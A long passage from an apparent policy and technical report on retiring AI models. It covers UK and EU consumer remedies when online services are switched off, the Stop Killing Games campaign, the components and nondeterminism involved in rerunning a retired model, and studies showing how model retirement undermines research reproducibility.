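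It is too early to judge whether the EU's rule on reasonable prices will do better. Six weeks after it took effect, *Right to repair* (Euronews, 2026) reported that many consumers still faced repair bills higher than the price of a new product. The smartphone rules have applied for longer, and compliance with at least one of them looks poor. *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* (Opsomer, 2026) reports that 80% of smartphones still lacked the repair information that manufacturers must publish, more than a year after the rules began to apply. Thomas Opsomer is the EU policy spokesperson for iFixit, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells repair tools and parts. Even so, anyone can check whether a manufacturer has published a repair manual, which is much easier than checking from outside whether it has enough circuit boards for the next seven years.

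## Paid online services that are switched off

The owner of a broken dishwasher can have it repaired if the right part is available, but a chatbot subscriber has nothing to repair because the model runs on the developer's computers. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has a separate chapter on digital content, meaning data that a business produces and supplies in digital form. One rule in that chapter concerns products that stop working when the seller turns off a server.

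### How long the server must stay on

Section 39(3) to (7) of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* applies when a consumer buys digital content under a contract that also gives them continuing access to a "processing facility". This is typically a server, run by the trader or another business, that receives data from the consumer and sends data back. It must stay available for the time specified in the contract or, if none is specified, for a reasonable time. The Act's official notes give two examples, music streaming and online games with very large numbers of players. The player's computer constantly exchanges data with the game's server, so the player's copy is of little use once the server stops.

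The Act does not define a reasonable time. Someone who paid £50 for a game in March and lost it in June would have a strong claim, while someone who had played it for eight years probably would not. Because the rule is a term of each consumer's contract, the time presumably runs from each purchase. A publisher that sells copies of a game until the week before it shuts the server could therefore owe money to its latest customers, even if the game is ten years old. The period for the parts duty, by contrast, starts when the manufacturer stops supplying the model.

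A seller can avoid this uncertainty by stating a fixed period in the contract. The notes mention 48 hours' access to an online journal and a one-month trial of an online game. The Act sets no minimum period. Section 47 lists the rights that a seller cannot exclude, such as the right to satisfactory quality, and section 39 is not on the list. A consumer could still argue that a term allowing the seller to switch off the server at any time is unfair under Part 2 of the Act, which regulates consumer contract terms generally. That argument would be hard to make against a prominently stated fixed period.

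While the facility is running, everything it sends must be of satisfactory quality, match the trader's description, and be fit for any purpose the consumer made known before the sale.

### Remedies for digital content

If the trader switches off the server too soon, the consumer has the same remedies as for faulty digital content. They can ask for a repair or replacement under section 43 and, if that fails, a price reduction under section 44. Much of the wording, including the exception for repairs or replacements that are impossible, comes from the rules for goods. The notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* describe a consumer who pays extra for early access to an online game and misses it because the server crashes. Once the early period is over, a repair may be impossible, in which case the consumer gets some of the money back.

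The remedies for digital content are weaker than those for goods. A consumer cannot reject faulty digital content or treat the contract as at an end because, according to the notes, data cannot be returned in any meaningful sense. But the price reduction can be as much as the full price, so someone whose film never plays may get a complete refund. A buyer of goods can claim money after one failed repair, whereas a buyer of digital content must show that the seller took too long or caused significant inconvenience. The government did not want to limit the number of repairs because new games often have bugs, and customers might report trivial ones to reach the limit.

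These differences depend partly on how the content is supplied. A buyer can reject a faulty game that came on a disc, because the remedies for goods apply, but cannot reject the same game if it was a download.

Specific performance is a court order to carry out a contract. A subscriber who wants a particular model has a better case for it than the owner of a washing machine, because nobody else sells that model. But English courts are very reluctant to order a business to keep operating, and would be unlikely to do so for a customer who pays £20 a month.

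### Whether a chatbot is digital content or a service

The Act has another chapter for services, which requires the trader to use reasonable care and skill. A subscriber would struggle to show that a developer breached that standard by deliberately withdrawing a model after giving notice, because the withdrawal may not have been careless. It therefore matters which chapter covers a chatbot.

The notes support classifying a chatbot as digital content, because they include software that is "largely or wholly stored and processed remotely", on the basis that some data must always reach the consumer's device. A chatbot also closely fits the definition of a processing facility, since the subscriber sends a question and the server returns an answer. However, section 39 assumes the trader has supplied some digital content before the consumer starts using the facility, and someone who opens a chatbot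 in a web browser may not have downloaded anything beforehand. The same is true of much music streaming, which the notes treat as covered. A court does not have to follow the notes, but it would probably reach the same result for a chatbot.

### A subscriber who preferred GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so in August 2025 but restored the model for paying subscribers after they objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced the second removal, which took effect on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though it acknowledged that some people preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. Existing conversations continued on newer models.

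Suppose a UK subscriber paid £20 on 28 January for a month of ChatGPT and used it only for GPT-4o. ChatGPT remained available after OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, but section 39 protects "any feature that the facility is to include under the contract" as well as the facility itself. The subscriber therefore has a claim if the contract included GPT-4o.

Whether a subscriber can object to losing GPT-4o depends largely on what OpenAI told them before the sale. Under section 36 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, information a trader must give about a product's main characteristics and functions becomes part of the contract, and the trader cannot change it later without the consumer's express agreement. If the sales page listed GPT-4o as a feature of the plan, the subscriber has a reasonable argument. If it promised access to OpenAI's latest models, OpenAI kept that promise by supplying GPT-5.2. Only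 paying subscribers could choose between models, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported, so the choice was part of what they were paying for, but offering it did not amount to a promise that every model would stay available.

OpenAI could also rely on a contract term that allows it to modify the product. Section 40 permits modifications under such a term if the new version still matches the product's description, even if it differs from the old version. A subscriber who found GPT-5.2 colder than GPT-4o would therefore have no claim on that ground alone, unless the description had promised GPT-4o or something very similar.

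If the subscriber told OpenAI before paying that they needed GPT-4o to finish a novel in a consistent style, the product would have to be reasonably fit for that purpose, unless it was unreasonable to rely on OpenAI's judgment. Few people discuss their plans with a software company before subscribing to a chatbot. The notes suggest that an email discussion with the trader would be enough, but that an email sent immediately before a download probably would not.

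If the subscriber could prove a breach, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a repair was impossible, because it had restored GPT-4o once before and was still serving it through the API after 13 February. Cost would not be a good defence either. Section 43, like the equivalent rule for goods, compares the cost of a repair only with that of a replacement, and for a model on a server, repair and replacement are effectively the same. The buyer of the washing machine with no control board had the opposite problem, since the claim was good but nobody could carry out the repair.

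The subscriber's main problem is that OpenAI's obligation would probably end on 27 February, long before a court could hear the case, because a monthly subscription probably counts as a contract that specifies a time. The subscriber would be left with a price reduction. GPT-4o was missing for the last 15 of the 31 days, so the reduction would be only £9.68 even if the model accounted for the whole value of the subscription, and £2.42 if a court thought it accounted for a quarter. The notes suggest a similar approach for a film that fails to stream, where the consumer gets back the part of the monthly fee that relates to that film.

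Consumers who pay for a year in advance would have more money at stake and could ask for the model back for a longer period. A developer can avoid even these larger claims by selling only monthly plans or by not naming a model in its product description.

### People with no claim under these rules

Free users have almost no rights under this chapter, because it generally applies only when the consumer pays. Section 33 lets ministers extend it to other contracts if consumers are suffering significant detriment, and the notes give the example of content that people receive in exchange for their personal data. At present, a free user can claim only if the content damages their device or their other digital content.

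Businesses and universities are not consumers. A consumer must be acting mainly outside their trade or profession, so an academic who personally pays for a subscription mainly for research is probably not a consumer either. The rejected job applicant in the earlier example has no contract with the developer.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some customers outside the Act kept it longer than ordinary subscribers did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task). That was seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. Neither date affected software developers and researchers who used the API. OpenAI evidently had commercial reasons to give these customers more time, and consumers' statutory rights made no visible difference.

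### The Stop Killing Games campaign

Players of online video games have asked for a much stronger right than a partial refund. Their campaign, Stop Killing Games, followed the closure of The Crew, a racing game from the French publisher Ubisoft. When Ubisoft took the game offline in 2024, people who had bought it could no longer play even its single-player mode, according to Gamereactor's *US Proposal Could Require Offline Modes Before Servers Shut Down* (2026). The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir went to court over the closure in March 2026, according to Rodriguez-Amat's *Stop Killing Videogames* (2026).

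In the EU, the campaigners used a European citizens' initiative, which requires the European Commission to examine and reply to a proposal that at least a million people sign. They collected 1,294,188 verified signatures and reached the required national minimum in 24 member states, according to the European Commission's *Commission to examine European Citizens’ Initiative called ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026).

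The initiative called for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. A publisher could comply by, for example, adding an offline mode or letting players run their own servers. The campaigners did not ask publishers to keep servers running forever or to give up their copyright. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026) records that they also told EU officials and politicians they wanted the law to cover only games that studios had yet to develop.

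The industry's two European trade bodies told the Commission that a general duty would be expensive and risky. Studios might have to redesign games extensively so that they work without servers, anti-cheat systems and payment features. Many games also contain material that the publisher licenses from other companies for a limited time. Once a publisher stops supporting a game, players may face security problems and abuse that nobody is responsible for handling.

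Consumer groups replied that people would rather keep the games they bought than receive compensation. They pointed out that some single-player games contact a server only to check that the player is a genuine customer, so the publisher could easily keep them working.

The two sides seem to have different games in mind. Rebuilding a game designed for thousands of simultaneous players takes far more work than removing a login check. Applying the duty only to future games weakens the publishers' case, because a studio that knows about it from the start can design an offline mode and negotiate longer licences. This would still cost money, and some online games would make little sense offline.

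### How governments responded

On 16 June 2026, the European Commission declined to propose a law because it considered the duty disproportionate. Its main reason was intellectual property. Copyright owners can generally decide whether and how to distribute their work, and for how long. A duty to hand over server software could also expose trade secrets. The Commission also cited the costs to publishers and the security risks to players, and noted that the European games industry was already losing jobs.

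The Commission also argued that EU consumer law already protects players. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a publisher that ends a game sooner than consumers can reasonably expect may breach the contract. The consumer can then end the contract and get back part of the price. If someone pays in advance for five years and the publisher stops after four, the refund covers the fifth year. It can also include in-game purchases and unspent game currency. UK law does not let consumers end a contract because digital content is faulty.

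A partial refund is a weak remedy for people who want to keep playing. Most of them never agreed a fixed period with the publisher, so the amount would depend on how long they could reasonably have expected the game to last. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how the directive applies, and few people would go to court over part of the price of a game. The Commission suggests that such claims could encourage publishers to support games for longer, but many more customers would have to make them.

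The UK government gave a similar answer to a British petition in 2025. It said it had "no plans to amend UK consumer law on disabling video games" (quoted by the Commission), but would continue to monitor the issue, and that sellers must comply with existing consumer law. For a game that depends on a server, that law includes section 39, so the length of a "reasonable time" may matter more to British players than anything in the petition.

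California came closer to passing a law. Its Protect Our Games bill would have required publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale or download, according to Rodriguez-Amat. A publisher that closed a game would have had to provide an offline mode, community servers or something similar, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. The bill set a fixed period, like the parts duty, and specified which reasons counted for the impossibility exception. The state Assembly passed it by 43 votes to 16 in May 2026. It failed in a Senate committee on 29 June, with four votes for, three against and four members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026). The committee left open the possibility of another vote.

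After the Commission's refusal, the campaigners began lobbying the European Parliament to include their demands in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, according to the law firm William Fry. The Commission presented its draft in November 2026 (Steininger, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The games industry immediately attacked the draft's restrictions on loot boxes, which are random rewards that players pay for, and on virtual currencies, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Those restrictions concern how a running game makes money, and would not keep it playable after it is switched off.

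### Handing over a copy or giving it to an archive

The campaign's solution would be much harder to apply to AI models. An offline version of GPT-4o would require OpenAI to publish the weights, so competitors could use the model too. The trade-secret objection is therefore stronger for a commercial AI model than for most old games, whose publishers have already sold much of the software to the public. Most subscribers also could not run such a large model at home. Requiring the developer to keep the model on its own servers would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to keep paying to run it, which the games campaigners deliberately did not ask of publishers.

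The refusals in Brussels and London concerned a duty owed to every customer, so they do not rule out a narrower duty to preserve software. The Commission objected mostly to the effects of giving the public working copies. Those objections have less force against a duty to let a few examiners use a model under supervision, although cost and confidentiality would still matter.

The Commission's alternative is a voluntary code of conduct for closing games, which it planned to start discussing with the industry and consumer representatives by the end of 2026. The code could include clearer warnings to buyers that a game may close and more partnerships between publishers and cultural heritage institutions. Lewis Silkin (2026) suggests that even a voluntary code may become a de facto benchmark for the industry. The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF), one of the two trade bodies that opposed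 a legal duty, has welcomed the plan. EGDF wants the code to be manageable for small companies and to ensure that games pass smoothly to museums and archives, which would make them available to players.

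## What must survive for a retired model to run again

Even if a developer keeps a retired model's weights, the product that people used had many other parts.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic found three causes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). It had lowered the default setting for how hard the model reasons, introduced a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The weights had not changed, so reproducing the assistant people complained about would also require the settings, software and instructions used in those weeks.

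### The weights, the tokenizer and the prompt format

Nobody can rebuild a model's weights from a description. Training normally starts from random numbers, so a second attempt produces different weights, even if the developer still has the data and can afford the computing. Engineers can remove this randomness if they plan for it. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, got identical results from two separate runs of further training on a small open-weight model. The team first had to change settings throughout the software, so the method doesn't help with a model trained years ago without those changes.

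Developers often round the weights to a shorter number format to save memory, so an archive should hold the version that people used. Researchers also need to know which snapshot to ask for. In the language-processing papers Dong and colleagues examined, only 14% of mentions of closed models include the exact snapshot.

The tokenizer splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number. The same number might stand for "river" in one model and a comma in another, so with the wrong tokenizer the model receives nonsense and its output is unreadable. Someone with the weights and many old records might work out much of the numbering by trial and error, but the tokenizer is a small file and easy to keep.

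The prompt format is the template that the serving stack puts around the user's text, for example to mark where the question ends and the answer should begin. A model trained on one template may give worse or merely different answers with another. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same models on different chips and found that the template for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output on up to 37.6% of prompts. An auditor who repeats a 2025 request in 2027 may therefore have to set the date back. If the template itself is missing, engineers can write a plausible substitute, but they can't be sure that it matches.

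### Instructions, settings and filters

The system prompt contains the product's standing instructions, which users usually cannot see. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer. InfoQ reports that wider tests later showed a 3% drop in quality on two models. Anthropic attributes the harm to this instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so an archive would need the whole prompt, not only this instruction. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, so anyone rerunning work from those four days would need a system prompt that was in use only then.

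If no copy of the system prompt survives, outsiders can ask the model to repeat it, but the model may refuse or get it wrong. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user said that word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. A dated archive of system prompts would settle such disputes.

The sampling settings, such as the temperature, take up a few lines in a file. Without them, an auditor can still run the model but may get a different mix of answers. If the temperature is above zero, repeating a particular answer also requires the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. Users may not know the settings because they did not choose them. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April. Most users kept the default, so their notes would probably not mention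 the effort setting.

Many products also have safety filters, which block requests or answers on subjects such as weapons. A filter is often a separate, smaller model with its own weights. Without it, the restored model may answer questions that the product would have blocked, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the public received those answers. The developer can build a new filter, but it will not block exactly the same things.

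### Tools, search indexes and other models

A chatbot may search the web, run code or look through a customer's files before it answers. Suppose a chatbot gave someone the wrong advice about a state benefit in 2025 because its search found an outdated web page. By 2027, that page may have gone. The same snapshot, asked the same question, would then find a different page and might give the right advice.

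For a chatbot that searches the web, the missing part is the search index, a stored copy of web pages that a search company arranges for quick lookup and constantly updates. If the chatbot's operator saved the search results with the answer, an auditor can give them to the model again and repeat the original question. But a new version of the question might lead the model to search for something else, and nobody would have saved those results. A business that connects a chatbot only to its own documents has a smaller problem, because it can copy the whole collection.

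A product may also depend on a second model. Users on Reddit noticed that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in the detailed logs. To restore such a product, the developer would have to keep both models, even if it retired them at different times.

### Software and chips

The inference software loads the weights and does the calculations. Two common programs, SGLang and vLLM, are open source, but large developers often write their own. If the software is lost, engineers can write a replacement from a full description of the model's design, though small differences in how the replacement does the calculations may change some answers.

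The old software may also contain faults that an auditor needs to see. Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025, which Anthropic blamed on "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and in its worst hour affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August. If an employer had used Opus 4.1 to sort job applications on 26 August, a corrupted answer might explain a rejection. Rerunning the model on a correctly configured server would not reproduce the fault, so the auditor would need the faulty configuration or at least a record of it.

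The software controls the chips through a program called a driver. Each driver works only with certain chips and certain versions of other software, so an old serving stack may not start on a new machine. Engineers can save the software and the driver together, but they still need a chip that the driver supports. Chips, the only physical part on the list, eventually fail, and manufacturers replace each generation with a new one. The weights can run on newer chips if someone adapts the software, but the answers may differ slightly.

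### Why the same snapshot gives different answers

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps. A computer that works out (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gets 1. If it works out 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) instead, it gets 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to −10²⁰.

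Language models usually work with numbers that have few digits, so the order of addition matters even for ordinary values. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that can represent 1 and about 1.008 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.008. But if 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

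The order can change because of other customers' requests. A busy server handles several requests together in a batch, which makes better use of the chip. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If it is the only request, the software divides the work between two parts of the chip. One adds a and b, the other adds c and d, and the software then combines the results. If there are four requests, both parts already have enough to do, so one part adds a, b, c and d in turn.

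A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised sections of the network. When those sections have limited capacity, which ones a token goes to can also depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025).

These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one different word may change the rest of the answer.

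*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured how often a model answers the same prompt differently. Researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the model always picked the most likely token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

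In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but usually matched very little after the first difference.

Changing the chip has a larger effect. Cooper and colleagues ran the same weights and software on three generations of Nvidia chips. Depending on the model and test, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. Splitting a model across a different number of chips can also change its output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

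A model can produce different text when it is run again and still get the same score. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point.

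### The cost of identical answers

Engineers can prevent much of this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is slower because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

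Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average. Zhao and colleagues, who tested much larger models, found that vLLM's equivalent cut text output per second by up to 74%. Gond and colleagues showed that a single customer can slow down everyone else. Their server produced 931 tokens a second when handling 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a deterministic answer.

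Other methods slow the server less. Gond and colleagues let the server work normally, then recheck only the requests that need a repeatable answer and redo any part that fails the check. Zhao and colleagues keep the batch the same size by filling empty places with dummy requests. Their method produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. An auditor could instead run one request at a time, which is too slow for a commercial service but may be acceptable for a few thousand questions.

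Deterministic modes do not always work as intended. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. This is a stricter test than comparing the text, because a small difference in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged. With one Llama model, most configurations matched every time. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four configurations sometimes gave different scores. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

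Most of these methods assume the chips and software stay the same. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other chips, software versions and number formats from their guarantee. This is a serious limitation for an archive, because the original chips may be gone when somebody wants to run the model.

To get the same text from different chips, Cooper and colleagues make every chip do the main calculations in the same order. Across three models and four tests, the text still differed on only one problem, and the final answer to it was the same. This is encouraging, but the models were small and all the chips came from Nvidia.

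Even a perfect deterministic mode is unlikely to reproduce an answer the model gave earlier on an ordinary server. The most common of the 80 answers about Feynman appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so someone who had saved one of the original answers would have at best about an 8% chance of seeing it again in deterministic mode. To be sure of repeating it, the developer would need the original set-up and every other request in the batch at each step.

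### Three standards of sameness

How much of the original set-up must survive depends on what counts as the same model. The strictest standard is identical output, where the same request gives the same text, token for token. Qin and colleagues also require the scores behind each token to match exactly. This standard can help check whether a particular snapshot wrote a particular answer. It is realistic only if the developer was using a deterministic mode when the model gave the answer and has kept the rest of the set-up.

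A less demanding standard is statistically equal scores, which lets the restored model word its answers differently as long as any change in its test results is no larger than chance could explain. Suppose a model originally got 70% of 500 questions right. The standard error, which measures how much such a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, from 66% to 74%.

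If the restored model scores 67%, down from 70%, it has answered 15 fewer questions correctly. If it were tested on a fresh set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 2.9 points, so a 3-point fall could easily be chance.

An auditor who uses the original questions can be more precise by counting how many results changed. If 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is about √35 ÷ 500, or 1.2 points. The 3-point fall is two and a half times as large, so it is probably real. If 60 answers got worse and 45 got better, the net loss is still 15, but the standard error is about 2 points and the fall could be chance. The auditor can do this only if somebody saved the result for each question as well as the overall score.

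A small test makes this standard too easy to pass. Sarkar tested one model on only six prompts and scored how closely its repeated answers agreed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.89. A restored model could score 0.50 and still appear to match. An auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and use enough questions to detect it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars.

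The loosest standard is similar behaviour, such as refusing the same kinds of request or making the same kinds of mistake. The auditor has to choose which features to compare and how close they must be, so two auditors could reasonably disagree. This standard allows for a reconstructed prompt format or a new filter, so it would be a poor choice if the original prompt or filter might have caused the problem.

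For the rejected job applicant, statistically equal scores would probably be enough. The auditor would compare the results for many pairs of altered applications, all run on the same chips. Rounding would change some individual results, but there is no obvious reason why it would favour one group of applicants. A missing system prompt would be much more serious, because the employer's instructions to the model might have caused the discrimination.

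### The cost of storing and serving a model

Storing a model is far cheaper than serving it. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each weight needs one byte. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing one copy costs $20 a month.

To serve the model at a useful speed, the developer has to hold all the weights in the chips' own memory. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes each provide 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the calculations. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, all eight cost about $17,500 a month, almost 900 times the cost of storage.

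An audit needs the chips only while it is running. A week of chip use costs about $4,000, as much as nearly 17 years of storage. A deterministic mode would raise the cost of the same work to about $5,400 if it took 34% longer, or to about $15,500 if it cut the output per second by 74%.

These figures leave out the cost of keeping extra copies of the weights and of protecting them from theft whenever the model is running. The largest omission is probably engineers' time. Getting an old serving stack to work on current machines could take weeks, and a month of one engineer's salary could easily exceed the $4,000 for chips. Still, the estimate shows that keeping a model available for occasional audits costs much less than keeping it open to the public. A public service needs chips ready at all hours, and the total cost grows with the number of models. Anthropic has given this growing cost as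 a reason for retiring models.

### Which parts can really become unavailable

A developer retiring a model normally still has the weights, tokenizer, prompt format, settings, its own system prompts and filters, and any software it wrote itself. These are all files, so the developer loses them only if it deletes them, fails to back them up, or never records which version was in use. Poor records are probably the greater risk for the small files, since a system prompt used for only four days is easy to overlook.

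Deleting the last copy of the weights makes the snapshot impossible to restore, but storage costs about $20 a month, so the developer has little need to delete them.

Chips can become unavailable, as circuit boards do, but losing the original chips rarely prevents an audit because the weights will run on newer ones. The small differences in the answers matter mainly to someone who needs identical output, and Hawkeye may help with that. Cooper and colleagues describe it as a system that imitates the arithmetic of particular Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, though it is about ten times slower. Drivers usually come from the chip manufacturer, but the developer can keep copies of the versions it used.

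The parts most likely to disappear for good are those the developer never controlled, such as another company's search index or an online tool that has since closed. The developer can save the results these tools returned at the time, but can't run new queries on them later. If a model worked without such tools, a developer that has kept its files can seldom claim that an audit is impossible. But if a model searched the web and gave wrong advice about a benefit in 2025, an auditor in 2027 can restore the model but not the web as it was in 2025.

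## What researchers and auditors lose when a model is retired

A developer that has kept a retired model's files can usually run it again, but outsiders cannot. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much published research this affects.

### How many papers rely on retired models

Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. They used a language model to list the models that the researchers had run in each paper, and a manual check of 100 papers found the lists about 95% accurate. They then looked up when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had retired, or planned to retire, each of their models.

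Of these papers, 20,575 used at least one server-only model from the three companies. By 24 June 2026, the companies had deprecated at least one such model used in 71.6% of those 20,575 papers, and had shut down at least one in 34.3%. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), they had shut down every such model used.

The 71.6% figure overstates what researchers had lost by June, because many of the deprecated models were still running. In 7,656 papers, at least one model was due to be retired but all the models used still worked. Both percentages also include papers that used a retired model only as one of many for comparison.

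But the gap between the two figures was closing quickly. According to Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026), OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and older versions of its o1 model on 23 October. An OpenAI email that a customer reposted as *Deprecation notice* also listed a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown that day. Every model that Dong and colleagues recorded as deprecated but still running had a shutdown date of 11 December or earlier. If the companies keep to those dates, the share of papers with a shut-down model will reach 71.6%.

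It will then rise further, because GPT-4o appears in 6,502 of the papers. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Under its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, so it is unclear why customers got only three.

Missing version names make the loss look smaller than it is. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact snapshot, so Dong and colleagues assigned retirement dates to many of the others by assuming that a company retires a whole family of models at once. But OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 seven months before the June version. Another 28% of mentions were too vague to match to any dated release, often because the paper said only "ChatGPT".

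In 2,746 papers, none of the companies' models could be matched to a date, so these papers are included in the total but cannot be counted as affected. Excluding them would raise the June figures to 83% for deprecated models and 40% for shut-down ones.

Medical research has a similar problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it. In 256 mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. That was true of 57 of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

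The 41.6% is a share of all mentions, including mentions of open-weight models, which have no retirement date, and products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no published versions. Among the remaining commercial models, the share is 54%. Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts and left out any that identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "Claude", so they probably missed many affected papers.

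Their 41.6% figure is also out of date, because GPT-4o had no retirement date when they did the work. Adding every mention of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would raise it to about 58%, although papers published before mid-January 2025 would fall outside the two-year limit. The team used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, through Microsoft's cloud service, to read the abstracts, so their own study may soon be impossible to repeat exactly.

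Retirement can affect a study that is still under way. Sarkar completed his first measurements on 11 June 2026. On 16 June the hosting company withdrew three of the fifteen open-weight models named in his paper, and on 15 July it withdrew seven more. He had tested whether models gave consistent answers about prompts with clearly marked rules, and he later ran a similar test on ordinary prompts. He wanted to know whether the same models did well on both, but only four models were in both tests, which was too few to tell.

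### Why attempts to repeat experiments fail

Angermeir and colleagues examined whether experiments on language models could be repeated if the models remained available, which a count of retired models does not show. They began with 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. When the team tried to run the code from those 18 papers, only five worked well enough to test.

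They repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They counted a published result as reproducible if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. None of the five studies was fully reproducible, although most of the results in two of them were.

The table shows the problems they met in the 18 studies, some of which had more than one.

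| Problem | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Missing code or data | 6 |
| Unclear or conflicting versions of supporting software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that did not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| An outdated connection to an outside service | 1 |

Retired models were therefore a common problem but not the main one. Three of the five studies that had lost a model could not be run at all, and each of those three also had another fault. A duty to preserve models would not help the 35 of the original 85 papers that shared no code or data. But researchers can sometimes fix the other problems themselves, for example by correcting the code or installing an older version of a program, while they can do nothing about a retired model.

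The two studies that had lost a model but could still be run show what happens when researchers have to use a different one. One had tested whether extra information in the prompt helps a model to summarise computer code. Most of the work had used Codex, which was no longer available, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only a part that used GPT-3.5. The original paper did not name a snapshot, so the team chose one from January 2024. With that snapshot, the extra information made the summaries of Python and PHP code worse. The other study had used an older OpenAI model to write search patterns for text. When the team repeated what they could of it with a newer model, 21 of 26 published results fell outside the expected range.

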